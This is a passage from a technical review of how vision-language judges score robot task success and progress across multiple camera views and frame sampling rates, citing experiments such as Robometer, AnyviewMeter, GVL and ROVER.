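Suppose a robot has just stacked one cube on another. Camera A shows the stack clearly, but the arm blocks camera B's view of it. The judge assigns probabilities to ten bins, as Robometer does. From camera A, it puts 0.9 on the bin centered at 0.95 and 0.1 on the bin centered at 0.85, for a score of 0.94. Camera B gives it no useful evidence, so it spreads the probability evenly, for a score of 0.50. The average of the two scores is 0.72.

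With an average of 0.72, a laboratory that counts only scores above 0.8 as successes would now discard a successful attempt. With five blocked cameras and one clear one, the average would be 0.57. When the arm moves out of camera B's way, the average rises from 0.72 to 0.94 although the cubes have not moved. A robot trained on increases in the score would get a reward of 0.22 for withdrawing its arm.

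If the two cameras provide independent evidence, and every level of progress was equally likely beforehand, the correct way to combine their probabilities is to multiply the two values for each bin and rescale the results to add up to 1. Camera B's even spread then changes nothing, and the score stays at 0.94. But this works only if the judge is uncertain when something blocks the view. If it is confidently wrong from camera B, multiplying can be worse than averaging.

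Tu and colleagues measured the effect of averaging scores across cameras on Robometer as released, using 30 recordings of the PickCube task from five cameras. The best camera's scores had a correlation of 0.788 with true progress. Averaging them with the worst camera's scores lowered the correlation to 0.434, and averaging the scores from all five cameras gave 0.501. If the best and worst cameras' scores vary by about the same amount, the correlation can fall to 0.434 only if the worst camera's scores are unrelated to progress or tend to drop as the robot makes progress.

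The figure for the best camera is somewhat optimistic, because finding that camera requires knowing the true progress, and a laboratory labeling new recordings doesn't know it. Giving more weight to cameras with a clear view is not a reliable substitute. On PegInsertionSide, it gave a correlation of 0.646, while equal weights gave 0.743.

It is also hard to choose one good camera in advance. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated humanoid robots partly on scores from a video-text model and compared four camera positions around the robot. For running, the camera at 180 degrees led to an average return (total task reward) of 875 out of 1,000, against 568 to 651 for the other three. For a difficult sitting task, the same camera was the worst of the four, at 452, and the camera at 270 degrees was the best, at 724. The paper's method films each sampled attempt from a random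 side and learns one reward function from all the videos. It beat each single-camera setup on two of four tasks, though on running it reached only 749. These numbers measure the trained robot's performance, so they are indirect evidence about the accuracy of the scores, and some of them varied widely between training runs.

Researchers still average scores across cameras, partly because this makes the scores smoother. *RMTL* (Ateş, Kahraman and Topal, 2026) scores each simulated frame from six fixed cameras with a CLIP-style model and uses the mean as the reward. The paper shows a moment when the six scores differ substantially, and in its plots the mean changes more smoothly than the score from any one camera, but a smooth score can still be wrong. In the main comparison, versions with a single general prompt failed to learn with either six cameras or one, so that comparison does not show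 how much the extra cameras contributed.

Averaging removes error only when the cameras' errors partly cancel. If the score from camera A is off by e_A and the score from camera B by e_B, then

|e_A + e_B| / 2 ≤ (|e_A| + |e_B|) / 2,

and the two sides are equal whenever both errors have the same sign. In that case, the average cannot be more accurate than the better camera.

Tu and colleagues' results for judges fine-tuned on single views suggest that such shared errors are common. In the two-camera tests, they paired each test camera with the same standard camera. On StackCube, the errors for the four groups of test cameras were 0.140, 0.153, 0.135 and 0.141. Averaging with the standard camera changed them to 0.145, 0.152, 0.143 and 0.146. These are almost exactly the values we would expect if the standard camera had an error of 0.150 and the errors never canceled. If a judge errs in the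 same direction from both cameras, the problem probably isn't specific to either view, and averaging can't remove it.

Averaging did help on PushCube, lowering the error at far angles from 0.163 to 0.111. But by the same calculation, the standard camera's error alone was about 0.06, so using only that camera would probably have worked better.

### Every view in one prompt

Putting all the views in one prompt lets the model check one against another, but it can still misjudge the outcome. For the grapes recording described earlier, Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B-it a start frame and an end frame from each of the three cameras in one prompt, and it answered "success". Its reasoning text described the grapes as inside the jaws, as they appear from camera 1, even though cameras 2 and 3 show them on the table.

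So supplying the decisive view does not guarantee that the model will use it. If the model had judged each camera's view separately and read cameras 2 and 3 correctly, a majority vote would have produced the right label. But this is a single case that Navasardyan and colleagues found while inspecting errors by hand, and they base no statistical claim on it.

Their benchmark scores do not show how often this happens. Of the thirteen FailBench sources that contain both successes and failures, seven provide one view and six provide two or three. Gemini 3 Flash has an average balanced accuracy of 0.80 on the single-view sources and 0.73 on the others. Gemma-4-31B-it averages 0.79 and 0.71. The lower scores can't be attributed to the extra views, because the sources with several views include the assembly tasks, on which the tested models had their lowest average score. A proper test would give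 one model the same recordings with one view and then with several.

*Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang et al., 2025) tested the underlying skill more directly, with 1,708 multiple-choice questions about synchronized views of real robots. Each question had five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. The best model, GPT-5, got 56.4%, while people got 91.0%. Matching an object across two views was especially hard for the models. GPT-5 scored 29.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.5%, compared with 95.0% for people. A model that can't tell which object in camera 2 is the one between the gripper's jaws in camera 1 will struggle to use one view to correct the other.

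The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. Most of the questions were also about positions, distances and planning rather than whether the robot succeeded. Models that control robots have a related weakness. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) deliberately gave such models contradictory camera views, and they struggled most when the views conflicted on where things were.

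The layout of the images may matter too. Some judges receive several views tiled into one picture. If the software then shrinks a grid of four views to the size of a single view, each view keeps only a quarter of its pixels. The fine-tuned judge in *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) encodes each view as a separate image to preserve fine detail.

Google promotes Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 for judging success from several cameras. However, Graesser and Xu point out that their single-view and multi-view tests contain different examples, so comparing the two scores does not show what effect the extra views had. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the successor model sorts video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, but does not compare one camera with several.

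### Letting the views exchange information

AnyviewMeter, the version of Robometer that Tu and colleagues adapted, processes both cameras in one pass. Its main addition for this purpose is a rule called synchronous block attention. Attention is the operation through which each token in a model draws on other tokens, and a mask determines which ones it may use. The rule works as follows:

1. The software arranges the frames in one sequence that alternates between the cameras: A's frame at moment 1, B's frame at moment 1, A's frame at moment 2, and so on. A progress token follows each frame.
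2. Robometer's original mask lets a token draw only on tokens that come before it. With one camera, this simply hides the future. With two, B's frame can draw on A's frame from the same moment, but A's frame cannot draw on B's.
3. AnyviewMeter instead treats all the tokens from one moment as a block. They can draw on each other in both directions and on all earlier blocks, while later blocks stay hidden.
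4. There is one exception. A frame cannot draw on its own progress token, which would only give it a summary of itself. It can still draw on the other camera's progress token.
5. The model computes the score for that moment from the last camera's progress token.

In the stacking example, tokens from the blocked camera B can incorporate information about the stack from camera A before the model computes any score. The model then computes only one score, so there is no second score to dilute it. The rule adds no trainable parameters. It does not make the score fully independent of camera order, because each token's position number still depends on that order.

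With two cameras, the lines of sight described in the previous section have another use, which is to help match regions between views. Before one token draws on another, the model compares a list of numbers from each, known as the query and the key. AnyviewMeter adds ray information to these lists in three of the model's 36 layers. Apart from an adjustable weight, one of the added terms starts out proportional to

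d_i · m_j + m_i · d_j,

where d and m are the direction and moment of each token's line of sight. This quantity is zero if the two lines cross or run parallel. If it is not zero, the centers of the two tokens cannot show the same point in the room.

The table gives the mean absolute error when one of the two cameras is at a far angle.

| Task | Separate scores, averaged | Both views in one sequence, original mask | AnyviewMeter |
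|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.034 |
| PushCube | 0.111 | 0.064 | 0.043 |
| StackCube | 0.143 | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| PegInsertionSide | 0.076 | about 0.05 | 0.031 |

Across all four tasks and all camera groups, AnyviewMeter's error was 41% to 69% lower than with averaging. Its error also varied less with camera angle. On PushCube, the single-view judge's error was 2.2 times as large at far angles as at familiar ones, compared with 1.3 times for AnyviewMeter. The standard camera, which was present in every two-camera test, probably accounts for part of this difference.

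On every task, more than half of the reduction in error came from the simplest change, training the judge with both views in one sequence under the original attention mask. When Tu and colleagues tested the other additions on PickCube, the new attention rule lowered the error from 0.049 to 0.037, and camera geometry lowered it to 0.034. They put the further reduction from geometry at 10% to 14%, compared with 14% to 27% when the judge has only one camera. The size of the attention effect is less certain, because the model with the original mask trained for half as many steps and averaged the outputs of both progress tokens.

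The exception in step 4 matters. On StackCube, a model with the original mask and the camera geometry had an error of 0.052. Switching to block attention without the exception raised the error to 0.079, and adding the exception lowered it to 0.045. Some of these differences could be chance, since Tu and colleagues trained each model only once. Their statistical intervals cover the choice of test recordings but not differences between training runs.

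The geometry requires calibrated cameras, and the effect of calibration errors on a real robot is unknown. Block attention needs only frames from the same moment, so a laboratory with uncalibrated cameras could still get most of the benefit. On PickCube, the error would be 0.037 without the geometry, compared with 0.034 with it.

### Two cameras on real robots

Tu and colleagues found a smaller gain on three real tasks with cups, using a fixed camera and a wrist camera. The error was 0.104 with the fixed camera alone, 0.103 with the two cameras averaged, and 0.081 with AnyviewMeter, about 21% lower than with averaging. Two of the tasks had only eight test demonstrations each, and the third had 30.

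Part of the remaining error may come from the labels, which tracked elapsed time. A judge could match such labels by counting frames, so Tu and colleagues also trained and tested the judges on edited clips, some of which ran backward, froze partway through, or jumped back a few frames and resumed. On the reversed clips, AnyviewMeter had a Kendall's tau of 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for averaging, so it was responding to the content of the images. But none of the demonstrations failed, so the test can't show whether joint processing would catch a missed grasp.

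Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, did include failures. Their judge receives images from all cameras at the start, at the goal, and at "before" and "after" moments to compare. For an advance, it predicts the share of the remaining task that the robot completed between those two moments. If progress rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the robot has completed half of the remaining 0.6, so the correct output is 0.5. For a setback, it predicts the share of earlier progress that the robot lost, as a negative number, so a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 gives −0.5. In the method's "multi-perspective" fusion step, the perspectives are three reference points rather than camera views. The step averages the judge's predictions relative to the previous moment, the start and the goal.

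Tan and colleagues compared single-view and multi-view versions of this judge, each with eight billion parameters. They used 180 recordings of real robots stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk. For each task, a third of the attempts succeeded, a third partly succeeded and a third failed.

| Task | Correct with one view | Correct with several views |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 50 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
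| Folding a T-shirt | 50 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Clearing a desk | 51 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| All | 83.9% | 92.8% |

Errors fell from 29 to 13, with improvement in all three tasks. This is the best evidence so far that extra cameras improve verdicts on real attempts, including failed ones. With one view, the judge only matched GPT-5's accuracy of 83.9%. Tan and colleagues attribute the gain to the second camera showing objects hidden from the first, such as a block covered by a hand. That is plausible, but a wrist camera also shows small objects in more detail, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

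The judge's value-order correlation also improved, from an average of 0.89 to 0.94 when the frames were closely spaced. The correlation did not change on EgoDex, a collection of first-person videos of people using their hands, probably because first-person recordings have only one view.

Even a model trained to combine camera views can do worse on some tasks when it is given more of them. Zoppellari and colleagues fed features from the head camera and both arm cameras of Mobile ALOHA into one small network. On a scale from 0 to 100, its error was 4.9 points, compared with 6.2 for the head camera alone. The error fell most for wiping up wine (from 7.3 to 4.2) and washing a pan (from 7.6 to 4.9), where the grippers work close to the objects. But it rose from 5.4 to 6.3 for pushing a chair, although the paper's text describes the combined version as the best on every action. The arm cameras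 probably show little of where the chair is going, so the network has to learn to ignore them for that task. About 300 demonstrations spread over six tasks may be too few for that.

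## How many frames are needed to tell success from failure?

Unlike a second camera, which shows the same moment from another angle, extra frames show other moments. These matter for labeling success only if the end of the recording leaves the outcome unclear.

### What the last frame can settle

If the instruction is to open a drawer, the last frame is usually enough to tell whether the robot succeeded, if the arm doesn't block the view. But the last frame can't show whether the robot dropped a cup and picked it up again, or moved the wrong object and then put it back. Whether these mistakes count depends on the definition of success. Under Lee and colleagues' final-state rubric, a robot that drops a cup still gets the full score if the cup ends up undamaged in the right place. That rubric would not work for "move the red block before the blue one", because both orders can produce the same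 last frame.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) built simulated tasks in which order matters. In one, an agent on a small grid must visit a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one, and the image shows no trace of earlier visits. They used the model Gemma-4-31B to produce rewards in two ways. In the first, they asked it whether the agent had completed the whole task. In the second, they asked only about simple facts, such as whether the agent was at a red triangle, and tracked the history with an automaton, a small program that moves to its next state when the model detects the right fact.

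Agents trained on the whole-task verdicts completed the sequence 14% of the time, compared with 100% for those trained with the automaton. The rates were 73% and 98% for opening a drawer and a window, a task whose result stays visible. Memory does not explain the whole advantage, because the rates were 2% and 87% for putting a cube in a drawer, where the instruction did not specify an order. The automaton also rewarded partial progress, and experts had written the automata used in training. These rates measure the trained agents' performance, so they are only indirect evidence about the labels.

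### How often a brief event falls between frames

Suppose a judge receives N evenly spaced frames from a clip of T seconds, including the first and last. The frames are

Δ = T / (N − 1)

seconds apart. If an event lasts d seconds and is equally likely to happen at any point in the clip, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

p = min(1, d/Δ).

In a 30-second clip, 32 frames are 0.97 seconds apart, so the chance of seeing a 0.4-second event is 0.4/0.97, or about 41%. With 8 frames, the chance is about 9%.

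| Frames in a 30-second clip | Spacing | Chance of showing a 0.4-second event | Chance of showing a 3-second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 s | 4% | 30% |
| 8 | 4.3 s | 9% | 70% |
| 10 | 3.3 s | 12% | 90% |
| 32 | 0.97 s | 41% | 100% |
| 76 | 0.4 s | 100% | 100% |

As in the apple episode, the evidence of an accident can stay visible for much longer than the accident itself, and that longer duration determines whether the sampled frames show the failure. If a dropped cup lies on the table for 3 seconds before the robot picks it up, 32 frames will always include one with the cup on the table, but they will probably miss the fall.

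A single frame may not be enough to recognize an event either. A picture of a cup just below an open gripper could show an accidental drop or a gentle release. Two frames of the event would show how the cup moved, but guaranteeing two frames of a 0.4-second event requires sampling 151 frames.

With a fixed number of frames, the gaps between frames also grow as recordings get longer. With the 32 stills that Navasardyan and colleagues used, the chance of capturing a 0.4-second event falls from 41% in a 30-second clip to 21% in a one-minute clip. A fixed frame rate keeps the gaps constant, but long recordings then produce very long inputs. Many set-ups therefore use a fixed frame rate up to a maximum number of frames, so the gaps still grow in clips long enough to exceed that maximum.

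### When sparse frames show the wrong motion

Sparse frames can also make one motion look like another, which is called aliasing. Suppose a robot drives in a screw at one turn per second for 30 seconds, and the judge receives 32 frames. The screw makes 30/31 of a turn between frames, which looks the same as 1/31 of a turn backward. Over the whole clip, the screw head appears to loosen by one slow turn, although it has made 30 tightening turns. Unlike a missed event, which leaves the judge with no evidence, aliasing gives it evidence of something that did not happen. To tell that the robot was tightening the screw, the judge would have to notice it sinking into the material.

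To avoid aliasing, the frame rate has to be more than twice the frequency of the motion. A clip with 20 repetitions therefore needs more than 40 frames.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your VLM is not good at counting pushups*, measured the effect of frame rate outside robotics. In their benchmark, PushupBench, models must count the repetitions in 446 exercise clips averaging 37 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash was the best model they tested, though Google has since released newer ones, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash.

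| Frames per second | Exactly right | Average error in repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4% | 5.4 |
| 2 | 36.8% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 40.5% | 3.5 |

The gain from 1 to 2 frames per second is large and fits the theory, since many exercises have a cycle of one or two seconds. The decline from 5 to 10 is much weaker evidence, because it is a difference of about seven clips. The main experiments limited the input to 112 frames, and the paper does not say whether the limit applied here. If it did, any clip longer than 22.4 seconds would have given the model the same frames at both rates, and the decline would mostly be noise.

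Two frames per repetition is a bare minimum. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to count, nearly half of the clips from their largest training source had fewer than three frames per repetition. They removed that source, along with every clip whose correct answer was 10, because those clips had biased the model toward always answering "10". The share of exact counts rose from 5.9% to 14.5%, even though the training set was 60% smaller.

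An earlier attempt sampled exactly two frames per repetition, and the model learned to count repetitions by halving the number of frames instead of using what the frames showed. A judge fine-tuned on robot recordings could learn a similar shortcut. If successful attempts stop early and failed ones run until a time limit, the number of frames at a fixed frame rate reveals the label.

### Tests with different numbers of frames

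Most robot tasks do not require counting, and on these tasks the evidence suggests that a few frames work better than one. It is less clear whether dozens work better still.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used two simulated tasks: pushing a mug under a coffee machine and closing a box with its cover. After each attempt, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B judged success from five evenly spaced frames, the full video or only the final frame, and its label served as the robot's reward. On both tasks, the robots learned best when the model received five frames. The paper reports this result only as learning curves averaged over five training runs. These curves measure robot performance, so they depend on how much each kind of wrong label harmed learning as well as on how many labels were wrong.

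Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that longer inputs make the judgment harder for the model. That could explain the poor result with the full video, but not the poor result with the final frame alone, which is the shortest input. Although the final state determines success in both tasks, the earlier frames may have helped by showing where the mug and the cover started, which makes it easier to see what has changed.

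Stronger models may be less sensitive to the number of frames. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings with human ratings of how physically plausible 800 AI-generated videos of robots and human hands were, and how well each followed its instruction. GPT-5.5's correlation with the human ratings was 0.620 at 2 frames per second, 0.618 at 4 and 0.620 at 8. The correlation for Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller open model, rose from 0.363 at 2 frames per second to 0.401 at 4, and then stopped improving.

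The lack of improvement from 4 to 8 frames per second may be partly due to a limit on the number of frames. The standard configuration allowed at most 32, which an 8-second clip reaches at 4 frames per second. If the same limit applied in this test, longer clips would have produced identical inputs at both rates. Frame rate also mattered far less than training. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on about 12,000 rated videos, its correlation rose from 0.401 to 0.719.

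Neither experiment used recordings of real robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) used them to test a fine-tuned judge with 27 billion parameters. The judge's standard input is ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera plus the final frame from any other camera. The test set had 459 attempts from laboratories and robots absent from the robot training data. *RoboJev* reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (guessing gives 0.5).

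| Judge | Input | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | Final frame only | 0.776 |
| RoboJev | Ten frames plus final views from other cameras | 0.890 |
| Its base model | Four frames | 0.880 |
| Its base model | Ten frames plus final views from other cameras | 0.900 |

With only the final frame, RoboJev ranked 22% of the success–failure pairs wrongly, compared with 11% with the full input. Its training included examples with only the final view, so unfamiliarity with that input is unlikely to explain the difference. But the full input also includes other cameras, which may account for some of the improvement. For the base model, going from four frames to ten reduced the wrongly ranked pairs only from 12% to 10%, and the wording of the prompt also changed. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the first few frames added.

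Four frames were also enough for newer general-purpose models to do well on many recordings. On 80 attempts at two tasks that RoboJev had not trained on, inserting a ring and unclipping a cable, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each had a balanced accuracy of 96.3% with four frames. RoboJev had 92.5% with its ten frames and extra views. On 135 clips from the robotics community, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 94.1% correctly with four frames, compared with 93.3% for RoboJev.

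The selection of those community clips may make sparse sampling look better than it is, though. Chen started with 200 clips and left out 65 because a human viewer could not clearly tell whether the attempt had succeeded. Attempts with a clear result probably need the fewest frames.

A model can still mislabel clips when it sees many frames. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a model that generates robot videos, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 100 real recordings, half of them successes. With 32 frames per clip, GPT-5 matched the human label on 78 recordings. It mistook only 5 of the 50 failures for successes but missed 17 of the 50 successes. The test used only one frame count, so it does not show whether more frames would have helped. GPT-5 is also now an old model.

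More frames are also unlikely to help much when the same detail is missing from all of them. On assembly tasks, where success often depends on whether two parts are touching, Navasardyan and colleagues found that no model exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60, including those that received the full clip.

### Why more frames can hurt

A perfect judge could not do worse with extra frames, because it could ignore them. So if a model's accuracy falls when frames are added to the original ones, the model is misreading evidence that was sufficient before.

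One possible cause is dilution. Attention divides a fixed total weight among the tokens in the model's input. In a simplified case, one token holds the decisive evidence and has a score that is higher by a than those of the other n − 1 tokens, which are all equal. Its share of the weight is

w = e^a / (e^a + n − 1).

The images in the mug and box tasks were 224 × 224 pixels, which gives about 49 tokens per frame in Qwen3-VL. Five frames have about 245 tokens, and 100 separate frames would have about 4,900. If a = 5, the decisive token gets 38% of the weight with five frames and 3% with 100. This loss is not inevitable, because real models have many layers and can learn to make the decisive token stand out more. GPT-5.5's steady results suggest that it handled its inputs well.

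Extra frames also create more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a judge checks each frame for a dropped object and is wrong 2% of the time when nothing has fallen. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N frames is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 15% for 8 frames and 48% for 32. With 32 frames, a rule that fails the attempt after any alarm would reject almost half of the attempts in which nothing fell, but it would also catch more of the real drops.

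Parac and Ardon had the same problem with their automaton, because one wrong label can put it in the wrong state. When they deliberately reversed 2% of the labels in a task that requires visiting six objects in order of color, the trained agents' success rate fell from 99% to 55%. It fell only to 79% when they kept a probability for each possible state instead of trusting every label.

Using more frames is worth the drawbacks when the event that determines success or failure is brief or its traces disappear. If the task is to open a drawer and the drawer is visibly open at the end, 30 more frames of the arm approaching the handle add little.

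### Adding a picture of the start and the goal

The judge can receive reference frames that show the scene before and after success, instead of more frames from the attempt. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated faucet, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. (The appendix describes the task as opening the faucet, while the main text says closing.) Half of the 20 images showed successes. In the failures, the robot's arm was in nearly the same position as in a success but had not moved the handle.

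The judge labeled all 20 images correctly when it was given a start frame and a goal frame. With only the instruction and the image to be judged, its accuracy was 42%, slightly worse than guessing. A perfect score on 20 images is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 83%, and all the images came from one task. Even so, the difference between the two conditions is unlikely to be due to chance.

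The improvement makes sense for a faucet, because a single picture doesn't show which handle position counts as open. The start frame shows what has changed, and the goal frame shows what the change should look like. Liu and colleagues added both frames at once, so the test doesn't show which one helped more. The start frame takes no extra work to obtain, unlike the goal frame, because every complete recording already contains it.

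The references stopped working when the arm was in a different place. On another 20 images, with the arm far from its position in the goal frame and nothing blocking the view, the judge recognized 2 of the 10 successes and 8 of the 10 failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing. The judge seems to have compared the positions of both the arm and the handle, despite a prompt to focus on the change in the target object.

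### Choosing frames by their content

That weakness led Liu and colleagues to choose which frame to judge by its content:

1. They fine-tune a video generator on three to five successful demonstrations. At the start of each attempt, it produces a video of what success would look like from there.
2. A small encoder computes embeddings of each real frame and of the later frames of the generated video, and the software compares them by cosine similarity.
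3. If no real frame reaches a similarity of 0.95, the attempt counts as a failure and the judge never sees it.
4. Otherwise, the judge receives the real frame with the highest similarity, along with the start frame and the last generated frame.

On three simulated tasks, this produced more accurate verdicts than always sending the final frame and required fewer calls to GPT-5.5. The final frame can be a poor choice because the arm may block the object or may have moved away from its position in the goal frame. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of frame choice, because the filter in step 3 also removed many attempts that the judge would otherwise have labeled.

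Choosing the frame that looks most like success is risky when success can be undone. If the robot stacks two cubes and then knocks them over while withdrawing its arm, the selected frame will probably show the intact stack. The judge would describe that frame correctly but give the wrong label if the instruction requires the stack to be standing at the end. Sending the last frame as well could help the judge detect the collapse.

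## Does the spacing of frames change estimates of progress?

Frame spacing can change a progress score even when the sampled frames show every important event. Most progress judges learn from labels that rise steadily with time. Such a judge can lower its training error by learning to estimate a frame's position in the clip instead of the state of the task. Anything that changes that position, such as cutting the recording or sampling it more densely, can change the score.

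### Labels that follow the clock

The t/T labels that Liang and colleagues used for Robometer don't require anyone to label individual frames, but they depend on elapsed time. If a recording lasts 20 seconds and the gripper lifts an apple at second 8, the label at that moment is 8/20 = 0.40. The table shows what happens to the label if someone edits the recording or the robot moves at a different speed.

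| Version of the recording | Apple lifted at | Total length | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 s | 20 s | 0.40 |
| First 5 seconds cut | 3 s | 15 s | 0.20 |
| 5 idle seconds added at the start | 13 s | 25 s | 0.52 |
| 5 idle seconds added at the end | 8 s | 25 s | 0.32 |
| Robot reaches for the apple at half speed | 16 s | 28 s | 0.57 |
| Everything at half speed | 16 s | 40 s | 0.40 |

The same picture of a lifted apple can have any label from 0.20 to 0.57. Slowing the whole recording evenly doesn't change the label, because it multiplies t and T by the same factor, but human operators rarely slow down evenly.

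The shortcut can take two forms. A judge that receives the whole clip as N frames can give frame k the score k/N. Spacing doesn't affect this rule, but every clip ends with a score of 1, including the failures. A judge that receives frames one at a time has no access to N, but it can learn how much the label usually rises per frame. If the training clips last about 20 seconds and contain one frame per second, each frame adds about 0.05. At two frames per second, this judge would score the task as finished after about 10 seconds.

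Liang and colleagues corrected their progress labels because operators often keep recording after the robot has finished. They examined ten recordings from each source and set the point at which the task usually ended. Where the end varied too much, they dropped the progress labels and used the recordings only to compare attempts. They did this for all 108,118 recordings from the Galaxea collection, which makes up about a tenth of the training data. The correction does not account for pauses in the middle of a task.

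### Why value-order correlation misses the shortcut

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced value-order correlation to test a judge on many kinds of robots without knowing the true progress. This version compares only ranks, so scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give the same correlation as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

As noted earlier, a judge that merely counts frames gets a correlation of 1 with time on a successful recording, and a judge that follows the task can score lower. Suppose a robot completes half of its task in the first quarter of a recording, stands still for the middle half of the recording, and finishes the task in the last quarter. A judge that reports this progress correctly gets a correlation of 0.88 under the Pearson formula that Liang and colleagues use.

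The difference appears when the test includes failures. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer and its general-purpose base model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections.

| Judge | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau across attempts | Final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer as released | 0.652 | 0.436 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | 0.727 | 0.102 | 0.008 |
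| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.884 | 0.802 | 0.302 |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL had a higher value-order correlation on successful recordings than the released Robometer. But it gave successes and failures almost the same final score, as we would expect from a judge that mainly raises its score as the clip goes on. Choosing between the two judges by this correlation would therefore have meant picking the wrong one.

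### Shuffling the frames

Ma and colleagues found the shortcut in a model that had not been trained on progress labels. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames of a recording in order and asked for a completion percentage for each. The percentages tended to rise steadily whatever the robot did. They hypothesize that such models learn from ordered video, so the order itself becomes a cue. The remedy they based on this hypothesis did change the scores.

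Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), works as follows:

1. The software takes 30 evenly spaced frames from the recording.
2. It puts the first frame at the start of the prompt, marked as the beginning of the task. Without this anchor, the model often couldn't tell whether a drawer was opening or closing, because both directions are physically plausible.
3. It shuffles the frames and asks for a percentage for each one. The model can use all the frames and the percentages it has already given.
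4. It puts the scores back in time order.

With the frames shuffled, a model that only raised its score from one frame to the next would produce a random order. To test whether GVL could separate successes from failures, Ma and colleagues used six simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 1,000 attempts at each and a success rate of about 50%. They counted an attempt as a success if its value-order correlation was above 0.5. This rule was correct 71% of the time, compared with 62% when they showed the model the full video and asked whether the attempt had succeeded. Without shuffling, the correlations for successes and failures had largely the same distribution, so no threshold could have separated them well.

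This use of the correlation is sensible because it includes failed attempts, but it still misses failures that come late. Suppose a robot makes steady progress through 29 frames and drops the apple in the 30th, and a perfect judge gives that last frame the lowest score. The correlation is 0.81, well above the threshold. If the last two frames show the dropped apple, the correlation is still 0.63.

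Shuffling also makes the task harder because the model can no longer use motion, which may be the only way to tell a grasp from a release. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation suits tasks without repetition, since a stirring robot passes through the same positions many times. On 250 household tasks for a real two-armed robot, the median correlation was only 0.12, though all the recordings were demonstrations by human operators. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one example recording with its scores. Those scores were again t/T, so the prompt gave the model the same time-based scale.

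Tan and colleagues later tried GVL on the 180 real attempts described in the section on second cameras. GVL correctly sorted 37% of them into successes, partial successes and failures, compared with 33% for guessing.

### The same attempt with 30 and 240 frames

Schroeder and colleagues tested GVL on their simulated kitchen videos, in which random movements mean that progress doesn't always increase with time. They compared GVL with a version that shows the frames in order, and with their own method, ROVER. ROVER splits a task into subtasks and shows the model at most three frames at a time: the first frame of the current subtask, the previous frame and the current one.

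All three methods did reasonably well on nearly perfect attempts, with correlations to true progress near or above 0.5 for most groups of tasks. On incomplete attempts, GVL and the ordered version were much less accurate than ROVER.

One of their tests measures the shortcut directly. The more random movement an attempt contains, the less closely true progress should follow the frame number. ROVER's scores showed this pattern, but those from GVL and the ordered version followed the frame number about equally closely however badly the attempt went. Shuffling therefore doesn't fully remove the shortcut. The model may be working out the original order from the pictures, then scoring the frames as if the attempt had gone to plan.

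The model's descriptions of each frame support this explanation. Schroeder and colleagues used them to answer questions such as whether the robot had picked up an object. With GVL and the ordered version, the answers included nearly every event that happened, but only 20% to 50% of the events they reported had occurred, so the model was describing the expected course of the task.

Both GVL and the ordered version were less accurate at moments when the robot had strayed from the demonstration, especially when the context held more than ten frames. For ordered frames, a longer context also means a later moment in the attempt, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that the number of frames caused the errors.

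A second experiment removes that problem. Schroeder and colleagues represented each video of ten pick-and-place tasks with 30, 60, 120 or 240 frames, or about 3 to 24 frames per second. The robot's behavior was identical, but as the frames became denser, the estimates from GVL and from ordered frames became significantly less accurate and the descriptions contained more errors. ROVER, which never shows more than three frames, was less sensitive. In a complete attempt, neighboring frames differ by an average of 3.4 percentage points of progress with 30 frames and 0.4 points with 240, so the model has to rank far more pictures that look almost the same.

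Limiting the context helped even without the subtasks. A version of ROVER that kept only the three-frame window did as well as GVL or better on short tasks, such as turning on an appliance, even though it showed the frames in order. This suggests that showing frames in order hurts progress estimates mainly in long sequences. The main results come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and newer models may handle long inputs better.

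ROVER also had higher correlations than GVL on real recordings, but these are harder to interpret. For DROID, the correlation was 0.55 with ROVER and about 0 with GVL, using the same Gemini model. Ma and colleagues had blamed their near-zero result for DROID on poor camera angles and hidden objects. ROVER's result shows either that the recordings contain enough information for a higher score, or that ordered frames make a higher score easier to get. ROVER's prompt includes the previous frame's score, so the model can also get a high value-order correlation on successful recordings by adding a little each time.

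### Random windows and rewound clips

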